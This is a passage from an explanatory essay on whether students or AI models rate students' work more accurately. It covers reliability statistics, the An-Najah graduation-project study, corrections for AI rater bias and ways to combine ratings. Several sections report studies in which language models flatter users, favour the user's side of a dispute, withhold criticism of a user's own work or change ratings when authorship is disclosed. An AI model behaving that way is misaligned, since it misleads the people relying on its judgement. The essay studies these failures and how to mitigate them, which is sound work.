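Several experts should score the work without seeing the self-ratings or the AI ratings. In *Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Standardized Patient Models for AETCOM*, a pilot study with 33 medical interns, one expert's scores had a reliability of .54, and the average of five experts' scores had a reliability of .85. Even a perfect rater's scores would therefore be expected to correlate only about .73 with one expert's scores, compared with .92 with the average of all five. Less reliable expert scores lower the correlations for both self-ratings and AI ratings, which makes any gap between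 them harder to detect.

The AI rating should be blind, and the student should write her own rating down before she reads it.

The last requirement is a suitable statistical test. Both correlations use the same pieces of work and the same expert scores, so one eccentric expert mark changes both of them. The ordinary test for comparing two correlations assumes separate groups and ignores this. Williams's test allows for it:

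t = (a − s) × √{(n − 1)(1 + c) / [2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − c)³]}

Here a is the AI ratings' correlation with the experts' ratings, s is the self-ratings' correlation with the experts' ratings, c is the correlation between the AI ratings and the self-ratings, m is the average of a and s, and n is the number of pieces of work. D is 1 − a² − s² − c² + 2asc. The result has n − 3 degrees of freedom. Researchers often leave out c because it doesn't measure accuracy, but the test can't be calculated without it.

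### Eighteen graduation projects

*Assessing the Consistency of AI, Peer, Self, and Expert Assessments* (Taqatqa, Hakawati and colleagues, 2025), from An-Najah National University in Palestine, comes closest to meeting these requirements. It compared four kinds of rating for 18 graduation projects by education students. Each student rated their own project and anonymously rated a classmate's. ChatGPT-3.5 rated every project twice, and four experts provided the reference ratings.

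Everyone used the same rubric. The researchers had asked 21 specialists what examiners look for, collected 40 criteria, and kept the 24 that a panel of ten judges considered necessary. Some could be checked almost mechanically, such as a title of no more than 15 words, while others were about whether the project was original or useful to the community. The students had the rubric explained to them and practised on a sample, so they were better prepared than most people who rate their own work.

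| Rater | Average score | Mean error | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own project | 61.8 | +4.6 | 5.3 | .484 | .02 to .78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 55.2 | −2.0 | 7.7 | .897 | .74 to .96 |
| Classmates | 53.6 | −3.7 | 10.5 | .380 | −.11 to .72 |
| Experts | 57.2 | | 7.8 | | |

The intervals are not in the paper, but they follow from the correlations and the sample size. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into

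z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the self-ratings, z is 0.528, and the margin is 1.96/√15, or 0.506. Converting 0.022 and 1.034 back into correlations gives .02 and .78. In other words, these students may have had almost no idea how good their projects were, or they may have judged them better than people in nearly any other study of self-ratings.

The self-rating and AI intervals overlap slightly, between .74 and .78, but that doesn't mean the difference could easily be chance. The right check is Williams's test, which also needs the correlation between the AI ratings and the self-ratings. Taqatqa and colleagues don't report it, but given the other two correlations, .897 and .484, it must lie between about .05 and .82. The smallest t in that range is about 2.7, which gives a p-value of about .016. ChatGPT therefore ordered these projects better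 than their authors did, by more than chance would readily explain. The size of its advantage is very uncertain, since the true gap between the correlations could be anything from about .1 to about .9.

ChatGPT's scores were also closer to the experts' scores. The published spreads and correlations imply that its errors had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, compared with 7.0 for the students' errors. The limits of agreement are therefore roughly −9 to +5 points for ChatGPT and −9 to +18 for the students. Giving every project the experts' average score of 57 would have produced a slightly lower squared error than the students' own scores did.

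Although the students were too generous on average, some were probably too harsh. If their errors followed a bell curve, about a quarter of them, or four or five people, rated their projects below the experts' score. Students with good projects were probably more likely to do this, because when the experts scored a project ten points higher, the student who made it rated it only about three points higher, while ChatGPT rated it about nine points higher.

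A correlation of .897 is surprisingly high for ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, since much newer models have done far worse on essays. The rubric seems a more likely reason than the AI's objectivity and the consistency of its prompts, which Taqatqa and colleagues credit. A consistent rater agrees with experts only if its standard resembles theirs. With 24 fairly concrete criteria, errors on separate items can cancel out in the total, as they did in the handwritten exam that Claude marked. ChatGPT also rated all the projects in one session, which may have let it compare them with each other, whereas each project's author had seen little besides her own project and a classmate's.

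Taqatqa and colleagues checked the rubric by having two people score a single project. The two agreed on 20 of the 24 criteria, which suggests the wording was clear but can't show whether the four experts agreed about which projects were better. The researchers also argue that their sample was adequate because it could detect a correlation of .5 with 80% power, but that would take about 29 projects. With 18, the chance of detecting such a correlation is a little over half.

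The study is good evidence that an AI can rank work better than the people who produced it when everyone uses a detailed checklist. It is much weaker evidence for something like a history essay rated without a checklist. It provides almost no evidence about whether a current chatbot would be harsh or generous, because new versions of a model can be harsher or more generous than earlier ones.

### Evidence from other fields

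Published comparisons in other fields show whether the An-Najah results are typical. They can't show which rater is better, because they usually lack either the self-ratings or the AI ratings.

The AI's large advantage over classmates may not be typical. *Who Is the Most Accurate Evaluator?* (Usher and Faraon, 2026) compared grades from ChatGPT and classmates with the instructor's grades on group projects by 184 undergraduates. ChatGPT's grades differed from the instructor's by more than the classmates' grades did. ChatGPT tended to inflate the grades of weak projects, while classmates recognised weak work but were too strict with strong work. The study didn't include self-ratings, but if fellow students can grade a project more accurately than an AI, the students who made it might be able to as well.

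In one programming course, an AI's scores did not track human grades. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, compared human grades for 79 submissions with scores from a system that combined automated tests and a language model. The correlation was −.177, with a 95% interval of about −.38 to +.05, and the AI's average score was 60, against 81 for the human graders. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the AI and the humans recognised similar differences in quality because both sets of scores were skewed the same way, but similar skew can't show this, since randomly shuffling one set of scores among the submissions would leave its skew unchanged. Students whose self-ratings had even the modest accuracy found in most research would have ranked these programs better than the AI did. This is the nearest case to one in which self-ratings were more accurate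 than AI ratings, although the students were not asked to rate their programs.

*The reliability of resident self-evaluation of operative performance* covers 7,382 evaluations from 14 American academic institutions, in which trainee surgeons and their supervisors used a smartphone app to rate the trainee's performance in the same operations. The correlation between the two ratings was .47, almost the same as at An-Najah, but the errors went in the opposite direction. The ratings differed in 46% of evaluations, and the trainee's was the lower one in 80% of those, or about 37% of all evaluations.

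The gap widened as the surgeons gained experience, and it did not depend on how complex the operation was. Experienced trainees may expect more of themselves, or supervisors may become more generous to people they have worked with for years. An AI that rated videos of the operations could help to distinguish between these explanations, provided its ratings weren't also lenient. Either way, the An-Najah finding that people overrate their own work can't be used to predict how trainee surgeons rate theirs.

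*Student Self-Assessments in Clinical Operative Dentistry* compared 126 dental students' ratings of their own fillings with those of two faculty members. Fourth-year students rated themselves higher than the faculty did on most criteria. They gave themselves an average of 1.87 for the outline of the cavity, while the faculty gave them 1.38. Students and faculty agreed well on whether the filling matched the colour of the tooth, with an intraclass correlation of .80, but the correlations for the margins and the bite were below .5. The two faculty members agreed with each other almost perfectly, at over .99, which is so unusual for judged work that they may not have been scoring independently.

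ChatGPT-4o's ratings agreed poorly with experts' on a different kind of dental work, root-canal treatment. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and expert evaluation in endodontic education*, a pilot study, found correlations below .3 between the two on all five criteria. The intraclass correlations ranged from .36 for the taper of the canal to .45 for procedural errors, which are easier to spot. Neither the dental students nor ChatGPT agreed well with the experts on the finer points of shape. The students' .80 for colour matching doesn't show that they rate better than ChatGPT, because colour is easy to check against the tooth and ChatGPT wasn't asked to rate it.

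Self-ratings of presentations were better than usual. In *Leveraging Peer, Self, and Teacher Assessments for Generative AI-Enhanced Feedback* (Becerra and Cobos, 2025), 46 engineering students in Madrid rated their own ten-minute talks while watching a video of them. Students, classmates and the teacher used the same 15-item rubric, and the teacher also gave a separate overall grade.

| Rubric scores from | Correlation with the teacher's grade | Rank correlation |
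|---|---|---|
| The teacher | .88 | .89 |
| Two classmates, averaged | .69 | .68 |
| The student | .59 | .67 |

The students ranked the talks nearly as well as their classmates did, even though each talk had only one self-rating and two classm" ratings. The video may have helped by letting students see their talks as the audience did. However, the students and the teacher gave the same score on only 43% of rubric items. The teacher's rubric scores correlated with her grades at .88, so an AI with a correlation near .9 would have matched her grades about as well as her own rubric scores did. The study included no AI ratings and only one teacher.

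Practice may also help people rate themselves. In *Reliability of Self- and Peer-assessment in Evaluating EFL Students’ Oral Presentations*, self-ratings, classmates' ratings and teachers' ratings of 65 English-language presentations moved closer together over three rounds, five weeks apart. A study that collects a single self-rating from people who have never given one may therefore underestimate how well they could rate themselves with practice.

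AI ratings of clinical interviews seem to agree fairly well with human ratings. The models that Hasan and colleagues tested reached correlations with the average human rating of up to .80 for empowering the patient and .70 for empathy, but only .60 for being explicit. An overall comparison with self-ratings could hide such differences between skills, since a clinician might know whether she had explained the next step but misjudge how she came across. The clinicians in that study did not provide self-ratings for the comparison.

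Studies of counselling have collected both self-ratings and AI ratings, but not of the same sessions. The counsellors in the study by Kiuchi and colleagues were AI models, so there were no human self-ratings. The experts criticised shallow responses to the client's feelings, while the AI raters often gave credit for a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick planning. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy*, a family therapy study, found that therapists reported more use of three techniques than observers did, and less use of two others. The therapists were reporting what they had done, and a therapist can remember that correctly while misjudging how well it went.

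*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) compared the confidence of more than 90 novice counsellors with their skills in practice. The most skilled quarter tended to underestimate themselves. The study detected no difference in confidence afterwards between counsellors who practised with simulated patients and got AI feedback and those who only practised. But confidence in one's counselling isn't a rating of any particular session.

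### Comparing figures from separate studies

Direct comparisons are scarce, so the AI and self-rating figures here come from separate studies. In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve AI models scored Brazilian practice essays with correlations of .47 to .56. In the largest meta-analysis, the average correlation between language learners' self-ratings and their performance is .466. These figures appear to favour the AI models slightly.

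One problem is that a correlation depends on how much the work varies. If a rater's accuracy stays the same but the spread of quality changes by a factor of u, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A rater with a correlation of .50 in one class would reach .65 in a class whose work is 1.5 times as varied, and .36 in one whose work is two-thirds as varied. Language studies that mix beginners with fluent speakers can produce high correlations because the differences between learners are obvious. The Brazilian essays all came from people practising for the same exam.

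The essay scores came from unknown correctors and may also be less reliable than the measures of the learners' performance. If the essay scores had a reliability of .60, adjusting for it would raise a typical AI correlation from .51 to .66. If the language measures had a reliability of .90, the same adjustment would raise the learners' correlation only to .49. These reliabilities are invented, but plausible values could turn the AI's narrow lead into a large one.

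Another correction would raise the learners' correlation, which is lowered by differences in how harshly they rate themselves. If these differences accounted for a third of the variation in self-ratings and were unrelated to ability, removing them would raise the correlation from .466 to .57, higher than that of any of the twelve models. Whether to remove them depends on the purpose. A teacher with only one self-rating from each student can't remove them, but they don't affect a student comparing two of her own essays.

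The two figures also describe different judgements, because language learners often rate a general ability, such as how well they speak, rather than one recording or essay. For students scoring a particular piece of their own work, the closest available average is about .44. AI scores had a correlation with human grades of −.177 for the programs and .97 for the handwritten exam, so it is hard to say which figure is representative. Self-ratings and AI ratings can be hard to compare even for one kind of task. *AI-Based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment* found only a moderate correlation between ChatGPT-5 and five trained raters for 50 English learners, and those learners did not rate themselves.

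A direct comparison avoids most of these problems and can report mean errors as well as correlations, but it needs a much larger sample than the An-Najah study's 18 projects unless the gap is again very large. If the AI's true correlation with the experts is .60, the self-ratings' is .45, and the two kinds of rating correlate at .40, a study would need about 270 pieces of work to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

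## Correcting and combining self-ratings and AI ratings

Anchoring can remove a rater's consistent error, but not an unusual reaction to one essay. Detecting that reaction requires an expert to mark the essay, which makes the chatbot's mark unnecessary.

### Anchoring an AI model's scores

The simplest form of anchoring subtracts a model's mean error on the marked essays from its later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. In each of 200 random splits, Sunkavalli measured each model's error on up to 100 essays and corrected its scores for 400 others. The table shows the root mean squared error averaged over the models. This measure resembles the mean absolute error but penalises large errors more.

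| Correction | Marked essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the mean error | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the mean error | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the mean error | 100 | 160 |
| Match the average and spread of human scores | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Most of the improvement came from the first ten essays. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of s, a mean error measured on n essays is itself off by about s/√n, so the error left after the correction is

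remaining error = s × √(1 + 1/n)

With s at 159 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160, exactly as in the table. It also implies that the error would not fall below 159 points however many marked essays were used. Part of that error is the models' disagreement with the human scores on individual essays, and part is noise in the human scores, which came from unknown correctors.

A correction based on very few essays can do more harm than good. On average, it helps only if

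n > (s / mean error)²

By Sunkavalli's figures, two marked essays are enough to improve Nova Lite's scores, which were 148 points too low on average. Llama 3.3's scores were only 30 points too high on average, and improving them would take about 37 marked essays. So a student with three marked essays can usefully correct a chatbot that is very harsh or very lenient, but three are too few to correct a small average error.

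Matching the average and spread of the human scores stretches the model's scores, so it can undo range compression, which subtracting one number can't. But its advantage over subtraction was small enough to be due to chance. Matching the whole distribution did worse because it also copied quirks of the 100 essays that didn't recur in the others.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. At the pass mark of 600, a correction based on 100 essays reduced Nova Lite's false fails (essays that passed only on the human score) from 56% of all the essays to 10%, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction raises every score by the same amount, so it lifts some weak essays over the pass mark as well as good ones. Nova Lite still got 26% of the decisions wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions unassisted.

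These tests weren't part of the pre-registered plan, and some of the 26% may be mistakes in the human scores. Two trained raters disagreed much less often on one set of American essays, where one rater failed 4% of all essays that the other passed, compared with 66% for the typical uncorrected model.

A correction also applies only to the conditions it was measured under. The models' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Brazilian and American essays. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Brazilian essays shifted it by almost as much. A correction from history essays marked with a rubric may therefore be wrong for a chemistry report, or for a history essay marked without a rubric. If the model didn't know who wrote the marked essays when it scored them, the correction won't remove any flattery the model adds when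 it does know the author.

### Checking a new version and separating the criteria

Each new version of a model needs its own correction. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays reduced the false decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 from 133 points to an average of 0.1. However, a school that did this once could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Noticing the change takes fewer essays. Sunkavalli's method is to keep a fixed set, score it with both versions, and test whether the average change, d, differs from zero:

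t = d / (standard deviation of the changes / √n)

Each essay is compared only with itself, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Detecting a shift this way requires no human scores, though correcting it does. Tracking agreement with human scores was less sensitive and wouldn't have shown whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

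A separate remedy for halo is to ask the AI to rate each criterion in its own request. In a test with 125 essays and six of the cheaper models, this cut the typical correlation among sub-scores, after allowing for ability, from .31 to .16. The correlation fell for five of the six models. Sub-scores collected this way are less likely to repeat one overall impression five times, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, since random noise would also lower the correlation.

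### Asking without revealing the author

Many people try to prevent flattery by telling a chatbot not to flatter them. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, compared this instruction with changes to the user's message. Their 440 prompts covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and phrased the same claims as questions, statements or beliefs of varying strength. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two AI models scored the replies for sycophancy. The table shows how much each change reduced the scores, in log-odds.

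| Change | Reduction in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| A separate model turns the message into a question first | 1.68 |
| The answering model turns it into a question first | 0.97 |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| "The user believes" instead of "I believe" | 0.23 |

Asking a question leads to less sycophancy than stating an opinion partly by definition, since a plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The advice to ask questions is useful for the same reason. "What mark out of 20 does this essay deserve?" gives a chatbot less to agree with than "I think this essay is terrible."

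The last change had a small effect, but its wording, "the user believes", still reveals whose opinion it is, so presenting work as a stranger's could still help. *When Truth Is Overridden* attributed opinions to an actual third party, and its models were more sycophantic towards first-person opinions than third-person ones, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) provide a better test of hiding the user's identity. They wrote up 60 disputes from both sides and always gave the model both accounts, changing only which one the user claimed as "my side". GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.3 in log-odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.9. A student who adds "be brutally honest" to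 her prompt could likewise get a mark that is too low, and she couldn't tell from the mark alone.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model the verdict of a copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's. This worked better than any instruction. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time, but it did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Someone who already has the copy's verdict would do better to use it directly than to let the model reconsider.

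Telling a model to forget something works badly too. In a related experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, GPT-4.1 was told to imagine that it had never read an applicant's race and gender, and to judge only a version of the case without them. This instruction moved its answers further from those it gave when race and gender were actually left out.

The student should therefore start a new chat with any memory feature off, paste in the essay and the rubric, and ask for a mark before mentioning herself. When she wants help with revising, she can say that the essay is hers. If the mark then rises and she has given no new facts, she should keep the first one. Li and colleagues found that models withheld many criticisms once a story was the user's own, which supports this order. However, they didn't test it as a remedy, and the other two studies didn't test it on essays.

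Naming no author is probably safest. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), crediting manuscripts to prestigious or obscure authors barely changed the scores of two AI reviewers. One averaged 7.43 with authors hidden, 7.44 for prestigious authors and 7.38 for obscure ones. But *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study by Chae and colleagues in which telling an AI judge that a research proposal was its own, or another model's, shifted its ratings.

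Stricter prompts can reduce flattery but also make a model withhold deserved validation. *FIGS* (2026) compared a strictly factual prompt with one that asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had disclosed. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 17.5 percentage points but increased failures to give deserved validation by 40.9 points. The researchers had tuned the warmer prompt to do well on their own test, so it may do less well elsewhere. Follow-up questions in the same chat aren't a dependable fix either. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, they tended to make replies less validating but could also bring the model closer to the user's moral position.

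### Training people to rate themselves

People can correct their own ratings with the same arithmetic. A student who is usually two marks too harsh, give or take one, can improve her next self-rating by adding the difference between her mark and her self-rating on a single earlier essay. Someone whose errors go in both directions has no steady error to correct, so only better judgement will help.

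Rubrics are the best-supported way to improve that judgement. In *Do Rubrics Enhance Self-Assessment Accuracy?*, Krebs, Waldeyer and colleagues point out that researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that rubrics improve people's work by making their self-assessments more accurate. One experiment that did test this asked 93 high school students to write scientific abstracts and then judge them. Students with a rubric judged their abstracts more accurately, had a smaller average error and found the judging less demanding. An abstract has a fixed set of parts, so a rubric may help less with a history essay, where the hard question is how good the argument is.

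Worked examples should help with that question. Someone who has never read a detailed answer learns little from the word "detailed" in a rubric, but she can see what a 14 looks like by reading an essay that an examiner gave 14. Several of the Madrid students blamed their errors on not having read their classmates' essays, which the instructor had read. Their explanation is a reason to expect examples to work, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

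In *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, the accuracy of self-ratings also depended on the number of questions in the self-assessment and on the self-assessment's reliability. Students might therefore rate their work more accurately by scoring each criterion and adding up the results than by choosing one overall mark, since errors on separate criteria can partly cancel out.

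Practice gives less consistent results. *An Integrated Machine Learning and Hierarchical Variance Decomposition Pipeline* (2026) cites one study in which building self-evaluation into courses improved students' calibration and another in which general classroom training did not significantly improve it. The results may depend on whether students find out how far off their ratings were. A student who rates ten essays and never gets them back doesn't learn about her errors.

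### Whether AI feedback improves self-judgement

AI feedback could give people a better standard for judging their own work, or it could get them used to relying on an outside one. Few experiments have measured which happens, and several of the most relevant ones measured confidence instead.

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 48 people revised their writing with different kinds of AI feedback. One version scored the text against a rubric, explained why it hadn't earned a higher level, and suggested edits. An AI judge, whose scores two human experts largely supported, rated its users' revisions best, and those users also reported larger gains in confidence. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) likewise found that students in a structured feedback exercise were more confident in their self-assessments than students who could choose whether to get feedback, most of whom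 didn't. It warns that more confident self-assessments aren't necessarily more accurate. If an AI model overrates a student's work, its feedback could easily make her more confident in a worse judgement.

*Designing Against Deskilling* did measure accuracy, and found no detectable effect of practising with AI. The researchers also gave some of the people who practised with AI extra feedback designed to make them reflect on their own thinking, but it made little difference. This group guessed their test scores 0.60 of a question too low, against 0.53 for those who practised with AI alone. Both groups were large enough to make an effect of more than half a question unlikely. The group with extra feedback was slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (75% against 70%), but that could be chance.

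*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a system for a large biology course in which students had to explain each answer and state their confidence before GPT-4o gave feedback using both. Students reported doing the same in real exams, and Ahmad suggests that this habit may have mattered more than the sophistication of the feedback. These self-reports are encouraging, but they don't show that students' confidence became more accurate.

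A project at the Education University of Hong Kong, *Foster or Hinder Learning?*, plans to follow 90 undergraduates as they assess their own work with AI, and to test whether teaching them to write better prompts improves those assessments.

Better evidence supports forming a view before reading the AI's. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told when one unhelpful assistant was wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. Participants without that feedback followed good and bad assistants equally readily. A student who distrusts her chatbot may therefore still move her self-rating towards its mark.

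Writing down the first rating at least makes the movement visible. Experiments on advice often work this way, including *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people made a prediction, read an AI's and then made a final one. For numerical ratings, the share of the distance moved is

(final rating − first rating) / (AI rating − first rating)

A student who changes her self-rating from 50 to 56 after seeing an AI rating of 62 has moved halfway to the AI's rating. Without a record of the 50, she may later believe she chose 56 all along.

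### Combining the two ratings

Two independent ratings can be more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose a student's self-rating and an AI rating are both unbiased, meaning that their mean errors are zero, and that the errors are unrelated and have standard deviations of s₁ and s₂. If the self-rating gets a weight of w and the AI rating the rest, the variance of the combined error is

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂²

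This is smallest where its slope is zero:

2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² = 0

so

w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²) = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Each rating's weight is therefore proportional to one over its error variance. If the self-rating's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's have one of 6, the weights are .26 and .74. A self-rating of 50 and an AI rating of 62 then combine to 58.8. The error of the combined rating has a standard deviation of

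√[1 / (1/10² + 1/6²)] = 5.1

which is better than the AI's 6. A plain average would be 56, with an error of 5.8, so even equal weights would slightly improve on the AI alone.

Now suppose the student put her 50 in the prompt, and the AI moved halfway towards it and answered 56. Combining the two ratings with the same weights gives 54.4. This counts her rating twice, because it also makes up half of the AI's answer. Her rating's real weight is now .63, although it is the less accurate of the two. The error rises to 6.7, which is worse than using the blind AI rating alone.

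The errors can be related even when the AI rating is blind. Both raters might be too impressed by fluent prose, for example. If the two errors have a correlation of c, the best weight for the self-rating becomes

w = (s₂² − cs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2cs₁s₂)

In the example, a correlation of .3 reduces this weight from .26 to .18, and a correlation of .6 reduces it to zero, so the self-rating adds nothing. Range compression in both raters would also create such a correlation. A teacher with enough marked essays can account for all of this by fitting a regression that predicts the expert mark from the two ratings.

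For the graduation projects at An-Najah, combining the two ratings might bring a modest gain in accuracy. After correction for each rater's mean error, the students' errors had a standard deviation of 7.0 and ChatGPT's had one of 3.5, which gives weights of .20 and .80. If the errors were unrelated, combining the ratings with these weights would reduce the standard deviation from ChatGPT's 3.5 to 3.1. The gain would be smaller if the errors were related. Combining helps most when the two raters are about equally accurate.

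I found no study that applies this formula to self-ratings and AI ratings of the same work. The closest evidence is in Berger (2026). *Beyond AI advice* compares two ways of combining human and AI judgement on decisions such as medical diagnoses and spotting misinformation. One method showed people the AI's recommendation and let them accept or reject it. The other collected the person's decision and the AI's separately, and called on a second person when they disagreed. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets. This was partly because of the extra person, but Berger also found that people were too poor at telling good AI advice from bad to benefit fully from seeing it. These people weren't judging their own work, though, and authors may be more reluctant to change their opinions of theirs.

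### What only the author knows

The formula treats a self-rating as a noisier version of the AI's. But the student knows things the AI can't find in the essay, such as whether she copied two paragraphs, guessed a date or cited a book she never opened.

Whether this should change her estimate of the mark depends on what the examiner will notice. A guessed date that happens to be right loses no marks. Copied paragraphs may read well and earn a high AI rating, but she could lose the whole mark if the examiner recognises them. When she has copied paragraphs, the two ratings shouldn't be averaged, because the AI has rated the paragraphs as if she had written them.

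Knowing what you meant to write usually biases a self-rating in the other direction. The student knows that her third paragraph was supposed to answer an objection, and may give herself credit for an answer that isn't on the page. She can check by asking a chatbot, in a new chat, what the paragraph argues. If the summary doesn't mention the objection, the examiner may miss it too.

When she does share private knowledge with a chatbot, she should state it as a fact and leave out her verdict. For example, she can tell it "I wrote the date in paragraph three from memory" so that it can act on that information. Adding "This is probably terrible" mostly prompts it to agree with her or console her.

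### What to do about a large gap

Two honest ratings will often differ. With error standard deviations of 10 and 6, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(10² + 6²) = 11.7

so the 12-point gap between 50 and 62 is ordinary, and a gap of more than 23 should turn up about one time in 20. The history student's 11 and the chatbot's 17 are six marks apart out of 20, or 30 points out of 100, which would happen only about one time in 100. It is more likely that one of the assumptions is wrong. Perhaps one rater has a steady bias, the chatbot was flattering her, or she knows about a problem that it doesn't.

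The gap alone doesn't show which of these it is, so it's too early to average the two ratings. She should first get a blind rating that uses the examiner's scale and the rubric, since her 17 came from a chat that had neither. If that rating is 13, most of the gap has gone. If it is still 17, she can score each criterion herself, ask for the AI's scores in separate requests, and look for the criterion where they differ most.

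That often turns a dispute about the mark into a question she can check. If she gave herself 1 out of 5 for evidence and the AI gave her 5, she can count her sources and see whether each one supports the claim beside it. If she and the AI agree about the evidence but not about how much it matters, more AI ratings won't settle the disagreement. She could instead ask her teacher about the mark scheme, since the teacher can probably answer one question sooner than they could read the whole essay.
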